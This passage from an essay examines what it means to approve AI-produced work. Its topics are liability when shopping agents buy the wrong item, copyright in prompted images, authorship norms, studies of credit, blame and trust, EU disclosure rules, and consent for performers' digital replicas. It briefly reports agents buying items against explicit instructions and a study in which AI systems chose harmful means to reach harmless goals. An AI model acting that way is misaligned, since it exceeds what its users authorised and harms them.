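In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit also treated an AI agent's activity as the user's, though in a different area of law. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon had sued Perplexity over the AI assistant in its Comet browser. The assistant shopped in customers' password-protected Amazon accounts at their request, and Amazon alleged that it did not identify itself as an AI agent when it did so. In March, a lower court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction under federal and California computer-access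 laws.

The appeals court lifted the injunction. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026) quotes the court's description of how the assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The judges nevertheless concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that Perplexity had accessed them unlawfully.

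The judges were interpreting a 1986 anti-hacking statute, but if courts took the same approach to contracts, shoppers would find it harder to disown what their agents buy. Ballard Spahr (2026) reports that one judge, John Hinderaker, warned about the unintended effects of extending the statute to AI agents, and that retailers may still try to enforce their terms of service. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) adds that AI companies may still face other claims, including under contract law. No court appears to have decided yet who pays when a shopper's AI agent buys the wrong thing.

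### The United Nations model

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, proposed by the United Nations body for international trade law (UNCITRAL, 2025), includes a rule that depends partly on what the other party knew. The parties can agree on whose act an automated action is. If they haven't, it counts as the act of the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected and that person didn't know about the individual operations.

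Article 8 contains an optional exception. The other party can't rely on an automated action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If an agent orders 1,000 pairs of shoes for someone who has only ever bought one pair at a time, both conditions probably hold.

The exception works less well in the case of the blue shoes. Even if the merchant knew that the shopper wanted red, it could argue that the shopper should have expected an AI agent to get a colour wrong occasionally. This argument gets stronger as such mistakes become better known. Article 8 leaves other rules in place, so the shopper could still rely on a country's ordinary law of mistake.

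Countries have to enact the model law before it binds anyone. Consumers may need different rules, and the European Law Institute adopted a separate set for their digital assistants in 2025 (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*).

### The shopper signs for the blue shoes

AI agents already make wrong purchases. Desai and Riedl cite Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist whose agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs. Version 0.1 of AP2 included a table of possible disputes, including two in which an agent picks the wrong item. AP2 describes the table as only a guide, because each payment network will set its own liability rules. The table lists the key evidence for each dispute but doesn't state who pays. American law suggests some likely answers for the blue shoes.

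If the shopper asked for red but signed for a basket showing blue, the evidence in AP2's table is the signed mandate listing the blue pair. The shopper probably has to pay, whether or not they noticed the colour. Section 10 wouldn't help them, because they had a chance to correct the mistake on the consent screen.

The shopper could argue that the merchant had reason to know of the mistake, because in version 0.1 the merchant's software could receive the original request before preparing the basket. But shoppers often change their minds about colours, and signing for a blue item is good evidence that this shopper did.

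The loss may be small. One of AP2's sample mandates is for a $120 pair of shoes with a 30-day refund period, so a shopper who returned them in time might lose only the return postage. The same mistake with non-refundable concert tickets could cost the full price.

### The agent buys blue against instructions for red

In AP2's other example, the shopper signs an instruction for red shoes and the agent buys blue ones by itself. The key evidence is the difference between the instruction and the purchase.

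The shopper has a strong case whether a court treats the agent like a human assistant or as a tool. A human assistant would have had no authority to buy the blue pair, and a merchant that had received the instruction couldn't reasonably have believed otherwise. If the court treats the agent as a tool, the purchase counts as the shopper's own, but the merchant had reason to know it was a mistake.

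The result changes if the merchant never sees the instruction. Suppose the shopper types "red, size 9" into a private chat and the agent orders blue shoes through an ordinary browser. The merchant sees a normal order from a customer's account and has no reason to suspect a mistake. The shopper probably has to pay, but can try to recover the money from the company that supplied the agent. The shopper knew equally little about the blue pair in both versions, so the results differ because of what the merchant knew.

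### The shopper finds the charge and keeps the shoes

Suppose the merchant did have the instruction, and the shopper's bank then reports a charge of $120. The shopper expected to pay $120 for the red pair, so they can't tell the colour from the charge and have no reason to investigate. If a human assistant had bought the shoes, the shopper wouldn't ratify the purchase by ignoring the bank's message.

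When the parcel arrives, the shopper opens it, sees the blue shoes and wears them for a week. They now know the material fact and have taken the benefit, so if a human assistant had bought the shoes, the shopper would clearly have ratified the purchase. Even if nobody can ratify what software did, American sales law leads to much the same result, because a buyer who has had a reasonable chance to inspect goods and doesn't reject them in time has accepted them.

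If the shopper instead complains the same day and keeps the shoes in their box while waiting for a return label, they have the shoes but haven't approved the purchase.

The two bodies of law give different results if the shopper leaves the parcel unopened in a cupboard for two months. They still don't know the colour, so under agency law they probably haven't ratified anything. But they would probably have to keep the blue shoes under sales law, because it's enough that they had a reasonable chance to look.

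### Recovering the loss from the agent's supplier

A shopper who has to pay the merchant may still have a claim against the company behind the agent, but agency law, if it applied, could bar that claim. Under the American rule, a principal who ratifies a deal normally gives up any claim against the agent. The rule exempts principals who ratify only to avoid a loss, such as someone who keeps non-refundable tickets because they would otherwise lose the whole price. French and Belgian law let a principal adopt the deal and expressly reserve claims against the agent.

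Suppliers' terms may be a bigger obstacle. The Future of Privacy Forum describes companies using disclaimers to manage their responsibility for purchases, though courts may refuse to enforce terms that make users wholly responsible. It also recommends logs of what the agent did and why. These would help a shopper show that the agent ignored an instruction, or help the company show that the shopper approved the purchase.

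Small losses rarely reach a court. Suppose an agent makes a million purchases a month, one in 200 is wrong, and each wrong purchase costs the shopper $15 to return. Together, 5,000 shoppers lose $75,000 a month, but none of them has much reason to sue over $15. The supplier could reimburse them all by charging 7.5 cents more per purchase, and would then save money whenever it made the agent more accurate.

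## Does approving a text make it one's own?

The shopper who signs for the blue shoes probably has to pay for them, but nobody would say the shopper made them. People distinguish less carefully between committing to something and making it when the product is a text. The customer who receives the refund email can hold the shop to its promise, and will probably also assume that the manager wrote the apology. In Goffman's terms, the manager commits to the email without being its author.

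A person who signs a text can be liable for words somebody else wrote, because liability rules mostly depend on the commitment made by signing. Authorship rules depend on where the words or images came from, so approval alone rarely makes someone an author.

### Choosing the best picture

In 2022, Jason Allen won first place in the Colorado State Fair's digital art competition with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. According to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026), he made the image with more than 600 prompts to the AI tool Midjourney and then refined it in Photoshop. The U.S. Copyright Office offered to register his own changes if he disclaimed the parts Midjourney generated. He declined, the Office refused to register the whole image, and he sued in September 2024.

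One argument for people in Allen's position is "authorship by adoption". As the law firm Schwabe explains it in *Copyright Office Releases Second AI Report*, someone who selects one output among many because it best reflects their vision has shown enough judgement to deserve copyright. The U.S. Copyright Office rejected this argument in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025).

Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself. In the US Copyright Office's view, a prompt supplies the idea and the software turns it into a particular picture. Changing the prompt and trying again gives the user more pictures to choose from, but no more control over how the software makes each one. The Office compared this to rolling dice again. National Law Review's *USCO Releases Part 2 of its Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes the Office's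 conclusion that a user who settles on a picture has accepted the software's interpretation of the prompt but hasn't authored the result.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), its main brief in Allen's case, argues that an author must conceive and carry out the expressive parts of a work, and that "approving the result is not enough". In one of its examples, the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green owl-shaped pitchers, all with different forms, shades and eyes. In another, a request for a happy white bunny with low ears produced four bunnies. Several had high ears, one was missing an ear, and at least one looked unhappy.

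Allen replied that artists have always benefited from luck. He cited a 1951 case about engravings, in which a federal appeals court remarked that a clap of thunder might make a copyist's hand slip, and that the copyist could adopt the accident as their own. The Office answered that the court's decision didn't depend on this remark, and that the copyist's own hand made the slip. It read the case as allowing people to adopt their own accidents but not someone else's work.

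This answer is convincing for a person who types one prompt and likes the result. It is less convincing for someone who spends weeks steering the software towards a picture they already have in mind, because many artists also work by trying things and keeping what succeeds. The Office left open the possibility that better tools could give users enough control to be authors.

Editing and arranging AI output can already count as authorship. For the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, the US Copyright Office registered the human-written text and the arrangement of the images, but not the AI-generated images. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes another work, *Rose Enigma*, for which the artist Kris Kashtanova gave the software a hand-drawn illustration. The copyright covers the parts of the drawing that remain visible, such as the outline of a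 mask, but not the realistic lighting the software added.

By the same reasoning, a manager who rewrites half of a drafted letter may own the copyright in the new sentences, whereas picking the best of four drafts gives the manager no copyright in the wording. This matters little for a letter of apology, which few people will want to copy. But a company that publishes an unedited AI-written guide could be liable for a false statement in it and still be unable to stop a competitor from copying the guide.

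### What the courts have decided

American courts have settled that a machine can't be an author, but not the harder question of how much a person must contribute to be one. Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in an image that he said his AI system had made by itself. The Copyright Office refused, a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. Thaler claimed no creative part in the image, so the appeals court didn't have to decide the harder question.

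Allen's case does raise that question. Both sides had submitted their written arguments by spring, but Allen was still asking the court to overturn the refusal when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared in July.

In May 2026, Ankit Sahni's company filed a similar case in California. Sahni had photographed a sunset and told an AI tool to render it in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. His claim may be stronger than Allen's because he started with his own photograph, which he argues is still visible in the result. Both men say the Office acted arbitrarily, so even if they win, the court might only order it to look more closely at what each did.

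Other countries give the user a stronger legal claim to the work. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court recognised a man as the author of an image he had made with more than 150 prompts, which it treated as evidence of his creative effort. Laws in Britain, Hong Kong, New Zealand and India, all older than today's AI, allow copyright in computer-generated works for the person who causes their creation. That person still has to be human. Thyagarajan reports in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* that India's copyright office rejected an application that named an AI system as the author.

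### What medical journals ask of an author

Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which asks every author to meet four criteria:

- a substantial contribution to designing the study, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting the data
- drafting the paper or critically revising it
- final approval of the version for publication
- agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work

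Final approval is therefore necessary but not sufficient for authorship. A head of department who reads a colleague's finished paper and approves it is not an author, even if they offer to take responsibility for any mistakes. The Linux kernel's certificate requires less, since contributors can sign for code they didn't write if they have the right to pass it on.

In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues wrote that a language model can arguably meet the first two criteria but can't be accountable. It could be made to produce some form of approval, but not the kind journals want, which commits a researcher to answering for the work.

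Suppose a model analyses data and writes a paper, and a researcher who had no other part in the study approves it. Together they arguably meet all four criteria, but neither meets them alone, so the paper has no author. If the researcher revises the draft critically, they meet the second criterion but still don't meet the first. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) mentions some philosophers who call such texts authorless works and others who favour a form of co-authorship between the user and the system.

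### Blame without equal credit

Porsdam Mann and colleagues mainly argue that a person may deserve blame for an AI-written text without being able to earn equal credit for it. Carelessness is enough for blame, even if the person meant no harm, but credit requires some effort, talent or sacrifice. AI reduces the effort needed to produce a good text, but not the harm a careless person can do. Users therefore keep the full risk of blame while losing some of the chance of credit, which *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) calls "losing on both sides".

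Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested whether the public agrees. Their 1,802 participants in four countries read about Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. Robin had written the post from information on the internet, generated it with an ordinary language model, or generated it with a model trained on Robin's own writing. The post was full of useful information in some versions and disinformation in others. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

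Compared with writing by hand, using an ordinary model reduced Robin's credit by about 12 points in China, 19 in Britain and 25 in the United States. Blame didn't fall significantly in any of these countries, and in Britain it rose by 11 points. A programming error spoiled the comparison for Singapore.

This supports the claim about credit, but AI explains only part of the difference between credit and blame. Participants gave Robin more blame than credit even without AI, perhaps because Robin only skimmed the post in every version. Robin regained most of the lost credit when the model was trained on Robin's own writing, despite checking its output no more carefully, so participants seem to have rewarded the earlier writing rather than the approval.

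Blame doesn't always stay with the user either. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who gave an AI system a harmless goal, and the system chose harmful means to pursue it. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. If the user had approved the harmful means, blame might have shifted back to the user, but the experiment didn't test this.

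The refund email fits the argument. If the refund costs the shop money, the manager is to blame for not reading the fourth sentence. If it delights the customer, who returns to buy a dining table, the manager deserves no credit for generosity they didn't know about. But a manager who notices the refund and decides that the customer deserves it deserves credit for that decision, even though software wrote every word and the decision wouldn't earn the manager copyright in the email.

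A condolence note is a harder case, because the sender's effort is part of what the recipient values. In February 2023, after a shooting at Michigan State University, Vanderbilt University's Peabody College sent its students a message about caring for one another. A line at the end disclosed that the text was a paraphrase from ChatGPT. Students were offended, and an associate dean apologised for poor judgement. Critics wanted a person to have thought about what to say, even though nobody doubted that the college stood behind the message.

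Printed sympathy cards show that the sender needn't write all the words. Everyone knows that a stranger wrote the verse, so the sender claims only to have thought of the bereaved person and chosen a card. A fluent personal letter implies that the sender did more. If the sender tells an AI drafting the letter about the summer the dead man taught them to fish, and the letter includes it, the sender has supplied the part that probably matters most.

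### When the draft changes the signer's mind

Perhaps a text becomes the signer's own if they sincerely agree with it, whoever wrote it. This is most plausible if they would have held the same view without the draft, but the draft may have persuaded them.

Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. They were about twice as likely to argue for that side as people who wrote without the assistant, and their own opinions in a later survey also moved towards it. Most didn't notice the slant. Haste doesn't seem to explain the result, since people who spent several minutes on their posts also followed the assistant.

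Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, then ran two experiments with more than 2,500 people on topics such as standardised testing and the death penalty. They reported in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* that people's opinions again moved towards the assistant's. The suggestions influenced people more when they appeared as people wrote than when people read them as a list. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect.

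The researchers measured opinions soon after the writing, so the changes may not last. The participants also wrote with the assistant rather than approving a finished draft. A signer who only reads a draft may be harder to persuade than someone who helped write its argument, and a draft can't persuade a signer who doesn't read it.

One can also object that people get most of their opinions from others. If a colleague persuades a manager that late deliveries deserve full refunds, the manager now holds that view. *What Makes Creation Human?* treats an author as someone who can defend the work, respond to challenges, and revise or retract it. By that standard, the source of the signer's opinion doesn't matter, provided they can now give reasons for it.

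However, the assistant may have supplied the reasons too. Recipients may also need to know whether the text's signers reached their opinions independently. Suppose a council asks residents about a new road, and 500 of them send letters written with the same slanted assistant. Each resident may sincerely agree with their own letter, but the council would be wrong to count the letters as 500 independent judgements. A resident could reduce the problem by writing down their opinion before opening the assistant, just as a doctor can decide what to advise before reading a drafted reply.

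### "Mine" on the envelope

People often don't feel that AI-written text is theirs. In *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), 176 people wrote an email without AI, a proposal with ordinary AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI writing coach called Emma. On a seven-point scale, their sense of ownership was about 1 point lower for the proposal and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter than for the email.

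Some of this difference may come from the tasks, since people might feel differently about a proposal and an email even without AI. But the assistance was modest, because the software offered one sentence at a time, only when the writer asked, and the writer could ignore it. People who accept a whole draft with one tap have even less reason to feel it is theirs.

Suggestions that imitated the writer's style restored about 0.43 points of the lost sense of ownership. They also led people to use about five percentage points more of the AI's text. A tool can therefore make a text feel more like the signer's own while the signer writes less of it.

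*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* reports that, in experiments with 30 and 96 people, participants claimed authorship of AI-written text even when they felt little ownership of it. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text, but personalising the AI's writing didn't remove this mismatch. They were also more willing to say that a text belonged to its ghostwriter if they thought the ghostwriter was human. Signers may feel that they owe recognition to a person but not to software, and with AI there is no person to object if they take all the credit.

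### What recipients make of it

Recipients can't see how the signer feels about the text, but they react when they learn that AI wrote it. *Professionalism and Trustworthiness in AI-Assisted Workplace Writing* (2025), by Anthony Coman and Peter Cardon, reports a survey of about 1,100 professionals on messages such as a manager's congratulations to a team. When the manager had used only a little help from AI, 83% considered the manager sincere, compared with between 40% and 52% when AI had done most of the writing. Most people still called the heavily assisted messages professional, so they mainly doubted the manager rather than the prose.

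Patients' reactions were milder in a 2025 study at Duke University's health system, in which more than 1,400 people rated replies to invented medical questions. On a five-point satisfaction scale, they rated AI-drafted replies about 0.3 points higher than replies written by clinicians. Telling them that AI had written a reply lowered their satisfaction by only about 0.1 points. Patients may care less about who wrote a reply when it mainly gives them information. But the participants weren't relying on the advice, and a warm, detailed reply can contain an error that neither doctor nor patient notices.

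In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found a more general loss of trust. Across 13 experiments, people trusted someone who disclosed using AI less than someone who didn't. Changing the wording of the disclosure didn't remove the effect. Trust fell even further when a third party revealed that someone had used AI. Zindulka and colleagues write that Liu and colleagues found similar results for email, but note that what people said about AI didn't always match how they reacted to the messages.

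These results give signers little incentive to disclose AI use. Suppose a manager loses 10 points of trust by disclosing it and 20 if someone else reveals it. A manager who cares only about being trusted does better to keep quiet unless the chance of discovery is above 50%. Keeping quiet also prevents the recipient from deciding whether the AI use matters.

### Everyone knows that letters have ghostwriters

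Defenders of undisclosed AI drafts can reply that nobody expects important people to write all their own letters. Presidents have speechwriters, chief executives have communications staff, and a customer who gets a polite reply from a large shop doesn't imagine that the manager chose every word. If recipients already assume that the signer had help, the signature doesn't deceive them, and they can still see from it who takes responsibility for the message.

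This defence works only if recipients expect the help and the value of the message doesn't depend on the signer having written it. Both conditions hold for a notice that the shop closes at six, a routine delivery apology or a company's statement of its refund policy. They also hold for a head of state's speech, because listeners want to know what the government will do. Listeners would have more reason to complain if the speaker hadn't read the speech beforehand than if someone else had written it.

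The defence fails for a love letter or a student's essay. It is also weak for a job application if the employer is using the cover letter to judge how well the applicant writes. The reader of a letter of recommendation, however, mainly wants the referee's honest opinion of the candidate. A referee can therefore decide what to say and let software phrase it without misleading anyone about anything important, but a referee who approves praise that the software made up misleads the reader about that opinion.

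The doctor's reply is similar. Most patients probably don't care who chose the words, but they assume that the doctor has considered their case. The defence therefore holds if the doctor has read the record and decided on the advice, even though software wrote the reply, but not if the doctor has only checked that the draft sounds reasonable.

Congratulations from a manager fall somewhere in between. The low sincerity ratings in Coman and Cardon's survey suggest that many employees still expect the manager to have written most of the message. As AI drafting becomes normal, people might stop taking a well-written message of thanks as a sign of sincerity. Sending AI-drafted messages would then be less deceptive, but managers would have one fewer way to show that they mean what they say.

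### When a European publisher needn't label AI text

The EU has turned part of this defence into law. Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, an organisation that uses AI to generate or alter a text, and publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, must disclose that it used AI. This isn't required if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. This year's amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not this one.

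For example, a newspaper that uses AI to write a report on a local election doesn't have to label the report if an editor reviews it and the newspaper takes editorial responsibility. A website that posts AI-written election reports without anyone reviewing them must label them. The rule doesn't cover private messages such as the refund email and the condolence note, because nobody publishes them to inform the public.

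The exemption requires more than a name, since someone must also review the text. But it doesn't require them to change a word, and the Act doesn't define how thorough the review must be. The European Commission has organised a voluntary code of practice on labelling. The first draft, from December 2025, asked publishers that rely on the exemption to record:

- who holds editorial responsibility
- what procedures and staff they use for review
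- the date of the review and approval
- which version of the text the reviewer approved

These records would help a regulator establish that somebody approved a particular text. They wouldn't show how long the review took or whether the reviewer checked any facts. Jeffrey Stephan's employer could have produced a name, a date and a final version for every affidavit he signed.

There is still a good case for the exemption. Newspapers have always published text that passed through several hands, and readers rely on the newspaper to have checked it, not on the reporter to have written every word. Given how people react to disclosure, labels might also make readers distrust a carefully checked report as much as a careless one. The case is weaker for opinion columns, because people read them to find out what the columnist thinks. The exemption would apparently still cover an AI-written column on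 housing policy if an editor had reviewed it.

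## Can a performer approve a performance they never gave?

A columnist who approves an AI-written column accepts as their own words they didn't write. Someone who approves a recording made with their digital replica also accepts a delivery they never gave, including the pauses and tone. They often have to agree before the recording exists, so they can't see or hear what they are approving.

### From the replica to the finished scene

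A performer can consent to the making of a replica, to a kind of use, to a script, or to the finished recording. Suppose an actor plays a detective in a video game and lets the studio build a replica of her voice. She also agrees that the studio may use it for the same detective in a sequel. She makes both decisions without knowing what the detective will say. The writers then add a scene in which the detective admits to beating a suspect, and the actor would have turned the part down if she had known. Even if she reads the scene and accepts it, the software may deliver the confession as a boast where she would have played it with shame, and she can find that out only by listening to the recording.

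An actor who agrees to a kind of use gives standing authority, while one who approves the finished scene gives item approval. Item approval comes closer to meeting ratification's requirement that the actor know the material facts, but it takes far more time. If the sequel has 10,000 generated lines of four seconds each, hearing them all once takes about 11 hours, and approval fatigue would probably set in long before the end. If the software generates lines while people play, the actor can't hear them beforehand.

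### What the 2023 contract lets actors refuse

Digital replicas were a central issue in the 2023 strike by SAG-AFTRA, the union for American screen actors. The contract that followed, SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA*, distinguishes two kinds. A producer makes an "employment-based" replica with the performer's physical participation, usually a scan, for a film the performer is working on. An "independently created" replica shows a recognisable performer playing a character in a film they were never hired for.

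For the first kind, the producer must normally give the performer 48 hours' notice of the scan and get their consent. Using the replica in new scenes requires further consent, with a "reasonably specific description of the intended use". The performer must sign or initial each consent separately, so a producer can't hide it in the small print. When the replica does work the performer would otherwise have done in person, the producer generally pays them for the days it would have taken, which limits the savings from replacing them.

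A producer who wants to use the replica in a different film must get the performer's consent again and negotiate a price, and generally can't get that consent when first hiring the performer. The exception is a set of films identified in advance, such as a trilogy, if the producer describes the use in each one. An independently created replica also needs written consent with a specific description, except for uses that the US Constitution protects as free speech, such as satire.

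These rules cover the making of the replica and the kind of use. They don't require the producer to show the performer the finished scene, or even the final script.

How much control consent rules give performers depends on how the planned use is described. An actor who approves "The replica will fall from the castle wall in scene 42" knows fairly well what the replica will do, whereas "the replica will appear in battle scenes" would allow a scene in which the character kills a prisoner. Backstage's *Unpacking SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Regulations* complained about vague language, singling out the phrase "reasonably specific". In its *FAQs on AI*, SAG-AFTRA replied that an arbitrator would follow legal precedent and require a specific description, and that producers must seek consent again if their plans change.

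The producer needs no consent if the performance remains "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". The contract also exempts ordinary post-production work, such as removing noise, correcting pitch or making "an adjustment in dialogue". One of its examples is replacing talk of a plane crash in the version sold to airlines. Most such changes are harmless, but a small edit can greatly alter a character. An arbitrator might have to decide whether changing "I didn't take the money" to "I did take the money" counts as an adjustment.

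Under the 2023 contract, an actor who wins such a dispute can receive only damages, so an arbitrator can't order the studio to remove the scene. If a scene is worth $50,000 to a studio and the likely award is $5,000, the studio might do better to use the replica first and pay later, which makes the right to refuse more like a right to compensation.

### The terms since July 2026

The current film and television contract runs from July 2026 to June 2030. Members approved it with 91.4% of the vote, according to Screen Daily. It closes several gaps in the earlier contract (Association of Talent Agents, *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement*, 2026).

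The word "scripted" left one gap. Suppose an actor films a scene on 3 May in which his character refuses a bribe, and in June the writers decide that the character should take it. Under the old wording, the producer could alter the performance and argue that it matched the June script. Now a script counts only if the actor had received it by the last day he performed the scene. Read literally, the new wording still covers an early draft that the writers had dropped, if the actor was sent a copy.

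Producers can now also build a replica from the film's footage, without a scan. The old definition required the performer's physical participation, which left the status of these replicas unclear. The new terms give them the same protection as scanned replicas. Producers must now pay at least the rate for a day's acting for independently created replicas, which used to have no minimum price.

Under the 2023 terms, a producer could keep using a replica during a strike to the extent that the performer had already consented. Producers now can't do this when the use requires consent and the performer could have refused to work. Without this rule, actors who had signed consents before a strike would have helped to break it.

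The producer must also have a business reason for wanting a scan but doesn't have to volunteer it, so an actor who doesn't ask may sign without knowing why the producer wants the replica.

### Voices in video games

SAG-AFTRA's video-game agreement, which members approved in July 2025 after a strike of almost a year, requires employers to disclose more. According to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement Regarding AI* (2025), employers must tell performers the genre, the size of the role, whether they would be reprising an earlier role, and whether the material is sexual or violent or includes slurs. The actor who plays the detective would know to expect violence, but not necessarily that her own character would commit it.

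For most uses in future games, employers can't get consent when they first hire the performer, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* explains. Slator describes an exception for planned franchises. The employer pays a session fee for every 300 generated lines of about ten words each. Within 90 days of the game's release, it must also report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the pay.

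Consent ends if the use no longer matches the description. Performers can also suspend it for new material during a strike, according to Graphic Policy's *SAG-AFTRA Members Approve the 2025 Video Game Agreement* (2025), though Slator describes the suspension as automatic. But a strike doesn't allow a performer to withdraw a replica that a studio has already built into a game to generate speech in real time.

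Performers also learn least from a description of how their voice will be used when the speech is generated in real time. In May 2025, Epic Games added a Darth Vader to *Fortnite* who talked with players in the voice of James Earl Jones. Jones had died the year before, and his family had agreed to the use. Players soon got the character to swear, and Epic quickly changed the software. Nobody had written or approved those lines. SAG-AFTRA filed a complaint with the federal labour board about Epic's failure to bargain with the union, not about the swearing.

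The agreement's replica rules apply only if the result is "objectively identifiable" as the performer, according to Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA’s New Video Game Agreement* (2025). A studio could apparently alter an actor's voice until nobody recognised her and owe her nothing under these rules.

### When California voids a clause

California passed AB 2602, which took effect in 2025, for the many performers who have no union contract. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, quotes the sort of clause the bill's author wanted to stop, in which a performer consents to the use of their voice, "actual or simulated".

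*Labor Code section 927*, as published on Public.Law, makes a clause unenforceable for new performances by a replica if three conditions are all met. First, the clause allows a replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person. Second, it doesn't describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity, although according to a paper from the California Senate Judiciary Committee, there is an exception for uses that fit the contract and the "fundamental character" of the original recording. Third, the person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the terms set out clearly and signed, nor a union whose contract deals with replicas.

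Suppose two singers sign the same clause, which lets a label use replicas of their voices for any purpose, forever. The first had no lawyer or union, so the law stops the label from enforcing the clause against her when it wants a replica to record a new album. The second had a lawyer who negotiated the clause, so the label can enforce it. Her lawyer could warn her and ask for more money, but couldn't tell her what the replica would sing in 2040.

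The first condition may also leave a gap. A game character who talks to a million players at once does work that no actor could have done in person, so a studio could argue that the law doesn't apply to a clause covering that work.

New York has a parallel law for contracts made or changed since January 2025. A separate, better-known New York law has required advertisers since 9 June 2026 to disclose conspicuously when an advertisement features a "synthetic performer", with penalties of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones, according to Crowell & Moring's *Synthetic Performers, Real Consequences* (2026). But Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026) explains that the term covers only figures who are not recognisable as any real person. The law therefore requires advertisers to label an invented shopper, but not a replica of a real actor who agreed to appear.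 It also exempts audio-only advertisements, as Hunton's *New York Enacts Law Regulating the Use of AI Generated “Synthetic Performers”* notes, so it wouldn't apply to a cloned voice on the radio.

The proposed federal NO FAKES Act would give everyone in the United States a right to control replicas of their voice and likeness. Donaldson (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026 and sent it to the full Senate. The bill would make people and companies liable for making or distributing unauthorised replicas, and would require online platforms to remove unlicensed ones, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The bill would help most when nobody asked the performer. If the performer signed a licence, much would depend on what the law counts as a valid one. The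 version introduced in 2025 would have capped most licences at ten years, which would at least have required the label to ask the second singer again.

### Two chief executives, a prisoner and a mayor

In May 2025, two chief executives presented quarterly results through avatars. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, published an 83-second video of an avatar of Sebastian Siemiatkowski. Days later, an avatar of Eric Yuan, the head of Zoom, gave the opening remarks on his company's call with investors. Both scripts made clear that an avatar was speaking. Staff and lawyers usually draft such remarks, but news reports didn't establish who had written these or how closely either man had checked his avatar's performance. Yuan had evidently seen his, because he said that he loved it when he answered questions live after the remarks.

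Consent is a small problem here. Nobody could make either man accept a script he disliked, and Yuan could have corrected a mistake minutes later. But listeners may have lost some information. William Mayew and Mohan Venkatachalam found in *The Power of Voice* (2012) that the emotion in executives' voices on earnings calls gave some indication of their companies' later performance. A synthetic voice can sound confident whatever the executive feels. Zoom's investors could still hear the real Yuan answer questions, when he was under more pressure.

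Imran Khan, the former prime minister of Pakistan, had much less control. In December 2023, while he was in prison, his party played a four-minute speech in a synthetic version of his voice at an online rally. According to the news agency AFP, he had sent a shorthand script through his lawyers, the party had expanded it in his style, and ElevenLabs software had produced the audio. Captions identified the audio as an AI voice based on his notes. The party used his synthetic voice again in February 2024 to claim victory in the general election.

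Khan supplied the ideas for the December speech, but the reports don't show that he read the full text or heard the recording. The captions accurately described his role, and his supporters had few other ways to hear from him. But they couldn't tell which sentences came from his notes. If an aide had added a promise, it would have sounded as much like Khan as the rest. An aide reading the notes aloud could also have added one, but listeners would have remembered that someone else was speaking.

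In 2023, the office of Eric Adams, then mayor of New York City, sent residents recorded phone messages about city events in a synthetic version of his voice. The messages were in languages including Mandarin and Yiddish, which he doesn't speak, and they didn't disclose the use of AI. Adams said that people had stopped him in the street to say they hadn't known he spoke Mandarin. He defended the calls as a way to reach people in their own languages, but an ordinary translated message from his office would also have done that. He had approved the project, but he couldn't have judged the recordings without help from someone who understood them.

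### Actors have always been edited

Defenders of early consent can reply that actors have never approved most of what audiences see. An editor chooses among takes and may cut away before an actor's best line, a stunt double may perform the falls, and another actor may dub the dialogue for foreign releases. Actors accept all this when they take the job, and few can veto the final cut. On this argument, a replica needs no more approval than an edit does, and a rule that let every actor approve every finished scene would give actors as a group a power they have never had.

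The reply works well for changes that stay close to what the actor did. The 2023 contract gives the example of moving a performer from the front seat of a car to the back, which changes little that the performer would care about. The reply works less well for new scenes. An editor can make an actor look foolish, but only with things the actor did in front of a camera. A studio using a replica can create a scene even if the actor never did anything similar.

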